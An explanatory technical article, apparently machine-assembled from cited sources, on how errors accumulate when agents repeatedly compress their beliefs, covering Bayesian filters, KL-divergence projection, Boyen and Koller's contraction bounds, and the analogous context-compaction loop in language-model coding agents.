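# How errors build up when an agent repeatedly compresses what it believes

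## Belief states, summaries and the compression loop

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, such as a program that monitors a water plant or a language model that edits code. Its record of observations and actions grows with every step. Eventually the record no longer fits in memory or takes too long to process, and the agent has to work from a shorter summary. When the summary and the new entries added to it also grow too long, the agent compresses again, this time starting from its own earlier summary.

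Engineers have dealt with this since the 1960s with filters, which carry forward a probability distribution of manageable size. Language-model agents mostly carry forward a written summary. Either way, a mistake in one round becomes part of the input to the next, and it is not obvious whether such mistakes accumulate or fade. Theorems address this question for filters, but the evidence for summaries is mostly experimental.

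### Belief states and filters

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) credits the idea to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting in a world that the agent can't fully observe.) The belief state is useful because it can replace the whole history. If the world's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, two agents with different histories but the same belief state make the same predictions and have the same best action.

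A filter is a procedure that updates the belief state one step at a time. It first predicts how the world has changed:

$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to state $s$ at time $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $T(s' \mid s, a_t)$ is the chance that this action takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The filter then corrects the prediction with the new observation $o_{t+1}$, using Bayes' rule:

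$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{1}{N}\, \bar b_{t+1}(s')\, Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)$$

$Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)$ is the chance of that observation if the world is now in state $s'$. Dividing by $N$, the total of these products over all states, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a machine part is sound with probability 90%. Each hour a sound part has a 10% chance of breaking, and broken parts stay broken. Prediction therefore lowers the 90% to 81% after an hour. Then an alarm goes off, which happens with 80% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. The weights are 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.152 for faulty and 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 for sound, so the part is faulty with probability 65%. Skipping the prediction step would have given 47%. This mistake is easy to make. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), whose notation the formulas above follow, reports that an earlier version of its algorithm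 left out prediction by accident.

### Why exact beliefs outgrow storage

The arithmetic is easy, but the size of the belief is a problem. A world described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion possible states, and in general the exact belief needs a probability for each. If the variables were independent, 30 numbers would be enough.

Variables that start out independent rarely stay that way. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013, originally from 1998) gives a small example in which all the variables start out independent and each directly affects only a few others. By the third time step, every variable is correlated with every other one. With a shared observation, this takes only two steps. This happens partly because variables share causes. If one variable influences two others, learning about either of those two tells you something about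 the other. Observations also create correlations. When either of two faults could have caused an alarm, ruling out one makes the other more likely, even if the faults were independent before the alarm. Boyen and Koller conclude that the belief becomes fully correlated very early unless the process splits into completely separate parts.

A similar problem arises with continuous quantities. If a system is linear and its noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), a Gaussian belief stays Gaussian, and the Kalman filter can track it exactly with a fixed number of parameters. But suppose a valve in the system may be open or shut at each step, and the agent cannot see which. Each possible sequence of valve positions gives its own Gaussian, so the belief becomes a mixture of two Gaussians after one step, four after two, and more than a million after 20.

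### Projection and KL divergence

The usual remedy is projection, in which the filter replaces the belief after each update with the nearest one in a simpler family, such as single Gaussians or products of independent factors. A filter that always uses the same family is called an assumed-density filter.

"Nearest" requires a measure of distance, and the common choice is KL divergence (also called relative entropy), which measures how badly a distribution $q$ stands in for the true distribution $p$:

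$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two beliefs are equal, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Boyen and Koller preferred it to Euclidean distance because taking in an observation can multiply the Euclidean distance between two beliefs by an arbitrarily large factor, but does not increase their KL divergence on average over the possible observations.

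Suppose a machine has two parts from the same batch, with a 50% chance that both are sound and a 50% chance that both are faulty. A filter that stores the parts as independent keeps each part's 50% chance of being faulty but loses the link between them. The resulting belief has the smallest KL divergence from the exact belief of any belief that treats the parts as independent.

| State of the machine | Exact belief | Compressed belief |
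|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 50% | 25% |
| Only A sound | 0% | 25% |
| Only B sound | 0% | 25% |
| Both faulty | 50% | 25% |

The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The compressed belief still gives the right probability for each part separately, so asking about one part at a time would not reveal the error. The error shows when the agent has to reason from one part to the other. Suppose an inspector finds that A is sound. The exact belief now gives B a 100% chance of being sound, while the compressed belief still gives it 50%. The divergence is still 0.69 nats, so the observation has not reduced the error. Inspecting B as well would bring the divergence to zero.

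### The compaction loop

A language model's context window is the most text it can read at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language-model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model outputs, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the input for the next call. Compaction keeps this growing text within the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes it mainly through Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. When the text passes a threshold somewhat below the context window, Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a request for a summary, then replaces the conversation with that summary. Work continues until the text reaches the threshold again, and the model writes the next summary from a text that contains the last one. Each round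 is a compaction cycle. Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor also build each compaction on the previous summary.

Models reason less well as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, so developers often compact long before they reach the window's hard limit. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a documentation page from May 2026, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens, far below the million that some current models can read.

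Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, a worked example for developers who use Anthropic's models, prints two successive summaries from one run. The agent is working through five customer-support tickets, with a threshold set very low, at 5,000 tokens, for the sake of the demonstration. The first summary covers two finished tickets. It records that a customer's tracking number, 1Z856942470332, came up as invalid, and that another customer received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max. The second summary comes two tickets later. It still has both customers and both outcomes, but the tracking number has gone and so have the product names. It also lacks a note that the agent's draft reply to the second customer had held out the correct item and return instructions. The agent finished all five tickets, using 75,083 tokens against 113,507 in a run without compaction. (The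 two runs drew different tickets, so the saving is only a rough figure.)

Agents generally keep the full record in storage, but summarising afresh from it is expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with a window of a million tokens. Reading an 800,000-token history costs 8 dollars and writing a 100,000-token summary costs 5, for a total of 13 dollars for a single user query. At about 65 tokens per second, the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Reusing earlier computation (prompt caching) can lower the cost of reading but not the cost of writing.

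Most of the delay, though, comes from assuming a 100,000-token summary, and the compaction calls in Navid's run produced only 758 and 1,027 tokens. A 1,000-token summary would take about 15 seconds to write and cost five cents. Reading the history would still cost 8 dollars, which is a lot for every query but perhaps tolerable once per compaction cycle. Past a million tokens, the model can no longer read the history in one go, so this option is unavailable.

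### Three kinds of error

Boyen and Koller distinguish between the error a belief inherits from earlier rounds and the new error that the latest projection adds. They define the new error as how much the projection increases the belief's divergence from the exact belief. The comparison has to be with the exact belief because the belief being projected already contains errors. A projection can even bring the belief closer to the exact one by chance, if it drops a false correlation that earlier errors introduced.

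The error after many compressions need not be the sum of these contributions. A process with enough randomness makes old information less relevant, including old misinformation. Boyen and Koller used this to prove that, under certain conditions, the expected accumulated error stays below a fixed limit. Nobody has an equivalent result for summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues analyse a single compaction and list the repeated case as an open problem. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", but it doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy.

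Harm to decisions is a separate quantity. In the two-part example, suppose that A has been found sound, inspecting B costs 10 dollars and shipping a faulty machine costs 100. An agent with the exact belief ships at once. An agent with the compressed belief calculates an expected loss of 50 dollars from shipping, so it pays 10 for an inspection it did not need. If company rules require every part to be inspected, the two agents behave identically and the harm is zero, although the error is still 0.69 nats. Similarly, the tracking number missing from Navid's second summary did no harm because the ticket was closed. If the customer had written back to ask which number the agent had checked, the agent could not have answered from its summary.

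### Where the comparison holds

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set the two procedures side by side. A filter computes its new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. A summarising agent computes its new summary $m_t$ from the same ingredients, with the old summary in place of the old belief:

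$$m_t = \pi_{\text{mem}}(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{mem}}$ is the model acting as summariser. In two respects the match is exact. Both procedures are recursive, and both work within a fixed size. In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments the memory holds 1,024 tokens and the model rewrites it after every 5,000 tokens of new text, so a document of 1.75 million tokens means about 350 rewrites. Whatever one rewrite leaves out is gone for all the later ones, unless it turns up again in new text or the agent can fetch the original.

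The match gets looser when one asks what the summary says about the world. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the condition that a lossless summary would have to meet: the probabilities of the world's states given the summary must equal their probabilities given the complete history. An exact belief state meets it by construction. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, treats this as the goal of agent memory and calls the way language-model agents pursue it analogous to Bayesian filtering, "albeit messier". Liu and colleagues state outright that they do not claim their summaries meet the condition. What they define is the belief that a summary induces:

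$$b_m(s) = \sum_{h} w_m(h)\, b_h(s)$$

Here $b_h(s)$ is the probability an agent with the full history $h$ would assign to state $s$, and $w_m(h)$ is the probability of that history given the summary $m$. The sum runs over every history that could have produced the summary. For example, the summary "parts A and B not yet inspected" could have come from a history where the supplier mentioned a shared batch or from one where the parts came from different factories, and the induced belief averages the beliefs from both histories.

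That formula gives what an ideal reader could infer from the summary. A language model may infer something different, because a summary is text and usually comes with no probabilities. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings", but does not ask how sure the model is of any of it. *PABU* (2026) calls a compact text of this kind the agent's belief state and leaves the distribution implicit in the trained model. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that existing memory systems store conclusions as settled and so lose the uncertainty behind them. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that two histories may justify exactly the same belief and still lead a language model to different actions because their wording differs, which cannot happen with a filter. Some carried states are not human-readable, such as the encrypted item returned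 by OpenAI's compaction service, which its documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

Researchers therefore have to probe the model to find out how uncertain a summary leaves it. Liu and colleagues ask the model what progress it has made and what information it still needs, then measure how spread out its predictions are over the words of the answer. The drop in this spread over a run is a fairly good signal of task accuracy, with an absolute correlation of about 0.68. But a clear summary would score well even if it were wrong, so they also reward the model for getting the final answer right.

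The timing also differs. An assumed-density filter projects after every observation, while an agent that compacts at a threshold keeps the full text between compactions. Navid's agent, for example, compacted twice while handling all five tickets. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes an option that keeps the most recent turns word for word and summarises only the earlier ones.

This looseness can sometimes help summaries. A filter that stores the two machine parts as independent will always lose the link between them, because its family of beliefs cannot represent it. A summary can keep the link in one short sentence, "both parts come from the same batch". But a projection minimises a stated distance, so its designer can work out in advance what it will discard. A summariser is asked only for whatever would be helpful, and whether that sentence survives depends on whether the model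 happens to include it in each cycle.

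## Theory: when repeated projection errors stay bounded

In each round of an assumed-density filter, projection usually adds error, while the observation on average does not. The prediction step reduces error because it applies the same random change to the exact belief and the filter's belief, which makes them more alike. Errors therefore stay bounded if prediction removes old error as fast as projection adds new error. Boyen and Koller derived a minimum for how much error a prediction step removes when the world has finitely many states.

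### The mixing rate

Imagine two identical machines that start the hour in different states. If their condition changes at random, they may end the hour in the same state, and then it no longer matters where each one started. The mixing rate γ is the least overlap between the next-step distributions of any two starting states:

$$\gamma = \min_{i,k} \sum_{j} \min\big[\,T(j \mid i),\; T(j \mid k)\,\big]$$

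$T(j \mid i)$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. For each pair of starting states, the sum is the probability that their next-step distributions share, and γ is the smallest of these sums. γ equals one if the next state does not depend on the present one, and zero if some pair of states cannot lead to the same state in one step.

The machine part from the previous section breaks with probability 10% and never recovers. The two distributions overlap by 0 on "sound" and 0.1 on "broken", so γ = 0.1. A simpler example is a switch that flips with probability δ ≤ 1/2 at each step. From "on", its next state is "on" with probability 1 − δ and "off" with probability δ. From "off", these probabilities are swapped. The overlap is δ for each position, so γ = 2δ.

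### The contraction theorem

Boyen and Koller's theorem is that a prediction step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − γ:

$$D(\varphi' \,\|\, \psi') \le (1-\gamma)\, D(\varphi \,\|\, \psi)$$

Here φ and ψ are the exact belief and the filter's belief before the step, and φ′ and ψ′ are the same beliefs after it. Textbooks already showed that a random step never increases KL divergence, and that over many steps the divergence goes to zero for a broad class of processes. These results are weaker because they don't give a rate at which the divergence shrinks. Without one, we can't rule out that the filter adds new errors faster than old ones disappear.

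The proof splits the transition into a part that discards the starting state and a part that keeps it. For the switch, flipping with probability δ is equivalent to discarding the current position with probability 2δ and tossing a fair coin for a new one, and otherwise leaving the switch alone. The coin picks the opposite position half the time, so the switch flips with probability δ.

Between the two halves of this procedure, we can add a special state $c$, meaning "position discarded". Both beliefs give $c$ probability 2δ, so it adds nothing to the divergence (the logarithm of a ratio of one is zero). The probability of every other state is multiplied by 1 − 2δ in both beliefs. This leaves the ratios between the beliefs unchanged but shrinks the weights, so the divergence at this point is exactly 1 − 2δ times what it was. The second half of the procedure is the same for both beliefs, so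 it cannot increase the divergence.

With more than two states, different pairs of starting states may overlap in different places, and there may be no single replacement distribution that plays the role of the fair coin. Boyen and Koller therefore build a separate split for each pair of beliefs φ and ψ. They show that the transition is always a sum of two parts, one of which carries probability γ from every starting state and takes φ and ψ to the same result. That split would be wrong for other beliefs, but the theorem compares only these two. *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) describes the easier case where one replacement distribution works for every state. The transition is then equivalent to an erasure channel, which deletes its input with a fixed probability and otherwise passes it on unchanged, followed by another random step.

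Boyen and Koller believed that theirs was the first proof of a constant rate for KL divergence, but Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, trace the inequality for finite state spaces to a 1993 paper. Information theorists know 1 − γ as Dobrushin's coefficient. Boyen and Koller did use the inequality in a new way, to show that an algorithm works. Polyanskiy and Wu list about ten applications of such inequalities, from noisy circuits to differential privacy, and nearly all of them are meant to prove that something is impossible.

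### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that each projection adds at most ε to the divergence from the exact belief, and let $E_t$ be the expected divergence after step $t$. Prediction multiplies the old error by at most 1 − γ, the observation does not increase it on average, and projection adds ε:

$$E_{t+1} \le (1-\gamma)\,E_t + \varepsilon$$

If the filter starts with the exact belief, applying this repeatedly gives a geometric series:

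$$E_t \le \varepsilon\left[1 + (1-\gamma) + (1-\gamma)^2 + \dots + (1-\gamma)^{t-1}\right] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The limit depends heavily on γ but not on $t$, so it is the same after a hundred compressions as after a million. The table gives the numbers for the switch when each projection adds 0.01 nats.

| Flip probability δ | Mixing rate γ | Steps to halve an old error, at most | Bound ε/γ | Bound with the exact rate |
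|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | about 3 | 0.05 nats | 0.028 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 34 | 0.5 nats | 0.25 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | about 346 | 5 nats | 2.5 nats |

For example, suppose the exact belief gives a probability of 100% to the switch being on. At a divergence of 0.05 nats, the filter gives "on" a probability of 95%. At 5 nats, it gives "on" less than 1%, so a bound of 5 nats still allows the filter to put over 99% of its probability on the wrong state. There is no bound when δ = 0, which the next section covers.

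The last column comes from Polyanskiy and Wu, who give the exact worst-case factor for the switch as (1 − 2δ)². Boyen and Koller's theorem gives 1 − 2δ. When flips are rare, error shrinks about twice as fast with the exact factor, so ε/γ is about twice as large as it needs to be. Even with this correction, a lot of error can still build up when the world changes slowly.

### Many parts, and what factoring does

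The plain bound is far too loose for systems with many parts. For $N$ independent switches, each flipping with probability δ, Boyen and Koller calculate that the whole system's mixing rate is at most $(4\delta)^{N/2}$, although one would expect it to mix as well as a single switch does. For 30 switches and δ = 0.1, this is about one in a million, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is more than 9,000 nats. A filter that ignored all evidence and gave each of the billion states equal probability would never be more than 21 nats from the exact belief.

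The contraction really is this weak. Suppose all 30 switches are off and the exact belief is certain of it, while the filter gives some probability to "all off" and the rest to "all on". About three switches flip in one step, so the majority still shows which of the two starting points the result came from, and the step does little to reduce the filter's error. Engineers use the same effect when they send a bit many times over a noisy line and have the receiver take a majority vote. Polyanskiy and Wu confirm that the exact rate of contraction, too, vanishes exponentially as the number of switches grows.

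The trouble arises when the filter's belief is that the switches are all on or all off together. A filter that stores the switches as independent cannot represent that belief, and Boyen and Koller prove that this restriction is enough to avoid the trouble. If the parts evolve independently and the filter's belief is a product of separate beliefs about them, the whole system contracts at least as fast as its slowest-mixing part. The exact belief can have any correlations, which matters because the filter's designer controls only the filter's belief.

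With two parts one can see why. When ψ is a product, the divergence splits into three terms:

$$D(\varphi \,\|\, \psi) = D(\varphi_1 \,\|\, \psi_1) + D(\varphi_2 \,\|\, \psi_2) + I_\varphi(1;2)$$

The first two terms are the separate errors about each part. The third is the mutual information between the parts, which is the KL divergence between the exact joint belief and the product of the separate beliefs about each part. In the example of the two machine parts from one batch, it accounted for all 0.69 nats. By the contraction theorem, the first two terms shrink at the rates of the single parts. The third also shrinks, because each part's random changes weaken its link to the other. For the 30 switches, γ is again 0.2 and the bound is again 0.05 nats, provided ε is still 0.01.

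The error from the lost link shrinks faster than the other errors because both parts weaken the link. If each part has γ = 0.2, errors about single parts fall by at least 20% per step, and the error from the link falls by at least 36%. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) proves a general inequality of this type for any number of parts and for a wider family of divergences. It bounds the remaining error by an average over subsets of the parts, as though each part independently kept or lost its past. An error that shows only when five parts are considered together therefore remains only if all five keep their past.

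Independent parts are a special case, and Boyen and Koller treat it as a stepping stone. In most systems the parts affect each other. Let each part depend on at most $r$ parts and influence at most $q$ parts, counting itself both times. If every part has a mixing rate of at least γ, the guaranteed rate for the whole system is

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{r}\right)^{q}$$

The two kinds of connection reduce the guaranteed rate by very different amounts. A part with several inputs loses the information about its past as soon as any one of those inputs is erased, so the proof splits γ among them, dividing it by $r$. A part that influences several others passes information about its old value to each of them. That information is lost only when all of them lose it in the same step, so the probabilities multiply. With γ = 0.2 and $r = q = 2$, the guaranteed rate is 0.01. With $r = q = 3$ it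 is 0.0003, and an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of about 34 nats.

### The traffic and water-plant experiments

Boyen and Koller tested factored filtering on two models from real applications. BAT describes freeway traffic, and WATER describes the biological processes in a water purification plant. Both are dynamic Bayesian networks, which specify the variables that affect each variable's next value. Boyen and Koller simulated observations from each model, ran the factored filter alongside exact inference, and measured the divergence between the two at every step.

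In BAT the belief covers ten variables, which fall into two weakly connected groups of five. With one factor for each group, the error over a typical run of 1,000 steps averaged 0.0007 nats and peaked at 0.065, with no sign of growth. The filter took 0.11 seconds per step and exact inference took 1.72, about 15 times as long. In WATER, with three factors and a run of 3,000 steps, the error averaged 0.006 and stayed below 0.06 except for one spike to 0.14, and the filter was 31 times faster than exact inference. Letting neighbouring WATER factors share variables cut the average error to 0.0015 and the maximum to 0.018, but the filter was then only 13 times faster than exact inference.

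They then divided the BAT variables in three ways and calculated γ* for each. The error figures are averages over eight runs.

| Sizes of the groups | Guaranteed rate γ* | Average error | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 nats | 15 |
| 3+2+4+1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 nats | 20 |
| 3+3+4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 nats | 20 |

These rates don't give a useful guarantee. For the 5+5 division, a projection error of a millionth of a nat per step would give a bound of 25 nats. For the bound to be as low as the measured 0.0006 nats, each projection could add no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

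The theory does better as a guide to design. The 3+3+4 division ignores the structure of the network, which raises both $r$ and $q$ to 3. Its γ* is about a hundred times lower than that of the other two divisions, and its error was by far the largest. But γ* alone ranks 3+2+4+1 slightly ahead of 5+5, and the error for 3+2+4+1 was 25 times larger. Ranking this pair correctly requires ε, which is higher for 3+2+4+1 because splitting the groups of five discards more correlations at each step. Boyen and Koller made that argument before looking at the errors, so the ranking was a real prediction, although from only three cases. The two finer divisions also break a condition of the theorem, since they separate variables that affect each other within a single time step.

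The filter did much better than its guarantee partly because γ* is based on the worst pair of states and the most persistent error, and a typical projection need not produce that error. Observations also helped. They made the error fluctuate rather than settle at a constant level, but its average was usually much lower than without them.

A later experiment also suggests that BAT loses its past quickly. In *Approximate Learning of Dynamic Models*, Boyen and Koller estimated the parameters of the BAT network from simulated data, which involves estimating the state at each moment from both earlier and later observations. Using observations from only four steps ahead produced as good a model as using those from 1,000 steps ahead, while using no later observations produced a clearly worse one. The useful influence of an observation therefore seems to last a few steps, whereas a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸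 would allow it to last for millions. However, small remaining influences would not show up in the quality of a learned model.

Some of the error that remains comes from going through the data only once. In *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs*, Murphy and Weiss (2013, originally 2001) show that Boyen and Koller's method is equivalent to a single pass of loopy belief propagation on a modified network. On the water network, two passes could beat the single-pass method. On a traffic model trained on real freeway data, a few passes also beat it, but only after they damped the updates to stop the answers from oscillating. Extra passes require the full record of observations, so an agent that has thrown away its history cannot make them.

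### How large each projection error is

The bound needs a value for ε, which the filter cannot calculate without the exact belief. Boyen and Koller offer an upper limit on ε that the filter can calculate. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the projection reduces any state's probability. This limit is often very high, because a single improbable state can determine it.

Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, looked for something more informative. They analyse the divergence between the belief before projection and the belief after it, and show that for a factored filter this is a sum of mutual informations between groups of variables. The cost of a projection is thus the amount of correlation that it discards. Since the filter's belief was already factored one step earlier, all of this correlation must have arisen during that step. For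 groups $i$ and $j$ that the filter treats as independent, they prove

$$I(i;j) \le 3 \ln K \cdot \big(1 - \min[\gamma_{ij}, \gamma_{ji}]\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of joint states of the two groups. The rate $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how little the present state of group $i$ matters to the next state of group $j$, and it is close to one when the influence is weak. Two groups of five yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint states. If each group can shift at most 1% of the probability of the other's next state, the bound is 0.21 nats per step. Bringing it down to 0.01 would require an influence of about 0.05%.

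The same analysis helps decide what to keep. Cars on a freeway all respond to the overall traffic, so a filter that treats them as independent loses a real correlation. If it stores the traffic level together with each car, the cars are nearly independent given that level. This works best when the shared variable changes slowly, because its present value then carries most of the information about its recent past. Boyen and Koller also consider cars that usually ignore each other but occasionally interact strongly, as when one cuts in front of another. Their extended filter tracks the two cars jointly for $d$ steps after an interaction and then separates them. If each car has a mixing rate of 0.2, about 1% of the original correlation is left after ten steps. Anthropic's option of keeping an agent's latest turns word for word has a similar effect, but the size of that window does not depend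 on how strongly recent events are linked.

The divergence that Boyen and Koller analyse is not quite the ε of the theorem, and the two are close only if the filter's belief is already close to the exact one. The argument therefore assumes some of the accuracy it is meant to establish. They acknowledged this gap and wrote that they were still working on a formal link.

A projection can also make ε infinite, because KL divergence is infinite when the filter gives zero probability to something that is possible. Celikkaya, Shelton and Lam (2012), in *Factored Filtering of Continuous-Time Systems*, found this with a rival method that keeps only the most probable states. They used a model learned from a British household survey and asked how many children a person would have after several years as a student. In every state the method had kept, the person had no children. That was the most likely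 answer but not a certain one, so the divergence was infinite. Recording a likely explanation as settled fact in a written summary is the same kind of error, and the contraction theorem does not bound its effect.

### Averages and unlucky runs

The bound ε/γ is an average over possible observations, and a particular observation can increase the error sharply. Suppose the exact belief gives a fault a probability of 1%, and the filter gives it 0.1%. The divergence is 0.014 nats. Then an alarm goes off that detects 99% of faults but is also triggered by 1% of healthy machines. The exact belief rises to 50% and the filter's only to 9%, so the divergence jumps to 0.56 nats. The average divergence still falls, because the alarm had only about a 2% chance of going off, and when it stays silent the divergence almost vanishes. The spikes in the BAT and WATER runs fit this pattern.

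Spikes in error fade because the contraction theorem holds for any two beliefs, however far apart. Since divergence is never negative, an average of 0.05 nats means that the chance of an error above 0.5 nats at any given time is at most 10%. This bound may be too weak for an agent whose rare alarms are the moments that matter most.

A guarantee for every sequence of observations requires a different measure of distance. In their paper on learning, Boyen and Koller use the projective distance, which is the largest difference between two beliefs' log odds over all pairs of states. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in both beliefs by the same factor, so an observation leaves this distance unchanged. Prediction still shrinks it, and the same geometric series gives a bound that does not rely on averaging.

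The drawback is a weaker rate, which is again 2δ for the switch but zero for the machine part that can break and never recovers, although γ is 0.1. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters*, prove the corresponding result for systems that change in continuous time, and it also holds for every sequence of observations. Their rate is positive only if every state can change directly into every other state. They call this a very strong assumption but say it seems necessary for calculating an explicit rate. Other researchers have proved under weaker conditions that a filter eventually loses the effect of a wrong starting belief, without saying how fast.

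### Bounds for large systems

The exponent $q$ is the main weakness of γ*, and later work has partly removed this problem. Celikkaya and colleagues adapt the factored filter to continuous time, where only one variable changes at any instant. Their contraction rate does not depend on the number of variables or on how many others each one influences. The projection errors may still grow with the system, and Celikkaya and colleagues could not establish how. In their tests on a network of 20 yes-or-no variables and on the household model, the errors in single-variable probabilities rose at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

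The distance between two whole beliefs is also a strict measure of error when a system has thousands of parts, because small errors in each part add up. A user usually wants to know about only a few variables at a time, so *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013) and *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional factorial hidden Markov models* (2019) measure error locally. For filters that approximate the belief in small neighbourhoods, they prove error bounds that need not get worse as the system grows. These results rely on correlations that weaken with distance.

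Boyen and Koller's analysis also applies to newer factored filters. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, use it to analyze a filter that saves time by updating only the factors that an action could have changed. In tests on artificial systems with up to a trillion states, the filter was faster than several alternatives and had competitive accuracy.

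### When the model is wrong

All of these bounds compare the filter with an exact belief calculated from the same model. If the model is wrong, the exact belief is wrong too, and a filter can track it closely while both become increasingly inaccurate. The step about observations also weakens, because it averages over observations as the model predicts them. Boyen and Koller's experiments could not reveal the effects of a wrong model, since they used data generated by the model.

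Cohen and Fausti describe earlier work proving that, when the world mixes well, a filter with slightly wrong parameters always stays within a bounded distance of the correct one, and that this distance goes to zero as the parameters improve. A wrong model acts like a projection error in that it adds a little error at each step, which mixing removes. The earlier estimates were too loose to give useful numbers, and Cohen and Fausti supply error bounds that can be calculated. For more complicated filters, researchers often have to assume the contraction instead of proving it. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026), for instance, assumes it for a Gaussian filter, then shows that part of the accumulated error disappears with shorter time steps and part does not.

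Written summaries raise a more basic difficulty because they can skip the prediction step, where the filter accounts for how the world may have changed. Old errors shrink only in that step, so a summary that skips it doesn't get this benefit, even though the theorem places no condition on how the agent stores its belief and so allows summaries in principle. Suppose a summary carries the sentence "part A is sound" unchanged from one compaction cycle to the next. The part may be wearing out, and the exact belief becomes less certain every hour, but the sentence stays as definite as when the model wrote it. A later reader can allow for the elapsed time if the summary records when the inspection took place. Without that date, the error doesn't shrink, however fast the world mixes.

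## Theory: static facts, correcting observations and the cost to decisions

A switch that never flips is an example of a static fact, which is something true of the world that does not change while the agent works. The layout of a building is another, and so is a user's standing instruction. Prediction leaves beliefs about a static fact exactly as they were, so it cannot bring the filter's belief any closer to the exact one. The mixing rate γ is zero, and the recursion from the previous section becomes

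$$E_{t+1} \le E_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_t \le t\,\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 10 nats after 1,000 updates. If the exact belief gives the truth a probability of 1, a filter 10 nats away gives it a probability of about 0.005%.

A single static fact makes γ zero for the whole system, because two states that differ in that fact can never lead to the same next state. *Approximate Predictive State Representations* (Wolfe, James and Singh, 2008) restates Boyen and Koller's bound for systems that an agent controls, with γ as the lowest mixing rate of any action. In that version, γ is also zero if any available action leaves the world unchanged, however rarely the agent takes it.

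The limit tε is only an upper bound, and the actual error may be far smaller. For one thing, projection adds error only when there is something new to project. If nothing has changed and no observation has arrived, the belief already belongs to the simpler family and projecting it again has no effect. (A language model that rewrites its own summary may well change it even when there is no news.)

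Errors can also reach a ceiling. For example, a filter might track a yes-or-no fact using a sensor that is right 51% of the time, and store probabilities to the nearest 5%. If the filter starts at 50%, each reading moves it to 51% or 49%, and rounding puts it back to 50%, so its probability never changes. After 20,000 readings, an exact filter would very probably give the truth a probability above 99%. Each rounding can add about 0.02 nats, so tε allows an error of about 400 nats by then. The actual error cannot exceed 0.69 nats, because the rounded filter still gives the truth a probability of 50%. But the filter has lost all the evidence, as would a summariser that leaves out every weak hint as too minor to record.

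### Observations that correct old errors

Observations can also keep errors bounded, and they can do so even if the world never changes. The contraction argument used only the fact that an observation doesn't increase the divergence on average. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a more exact relation:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[D(b^{o} \,\|\, \hat b^{o})\big] = D(b \,\|\, \hat b) - D(P_b \,\|\, P_{\hat b})$$

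Here $b$ is the exact belief, $\hat b$ is the filter's belief, and $b^o$ and $\hat b^o$ are the same beliefs after observation $o$. $P_b$ and $P_{\hat b}$ are the forecasts of the observation under $b$ and $\hat b$. An observation therefore removes error only to the extent that the forecasts differ.

This explains why, in the example of the two machine parts from one batch, inspecting A removed none of the error and inspecting B then removed all of it. The exact and compressed beliefs gave the same forecast for A but different forecasts for B.

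Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, turned this idea into a condition on the sensors. They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in probability (the L1 distance, which is at most 2). The value of observation, written ω here, is the largest number for which every pair of beliefs satisfies

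$$\|P_b - P_{\hat b}\|_1 \ge \omega\, \|b - \hat b\|_1$$

If ω = 1, every observation identifies the state. If ω = 0, two different beliefs can give identical forecasts. The alarm that goes off with 80% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones has ω = 0.7, and the sensor that is right 51% of the time has ω = 0.02.

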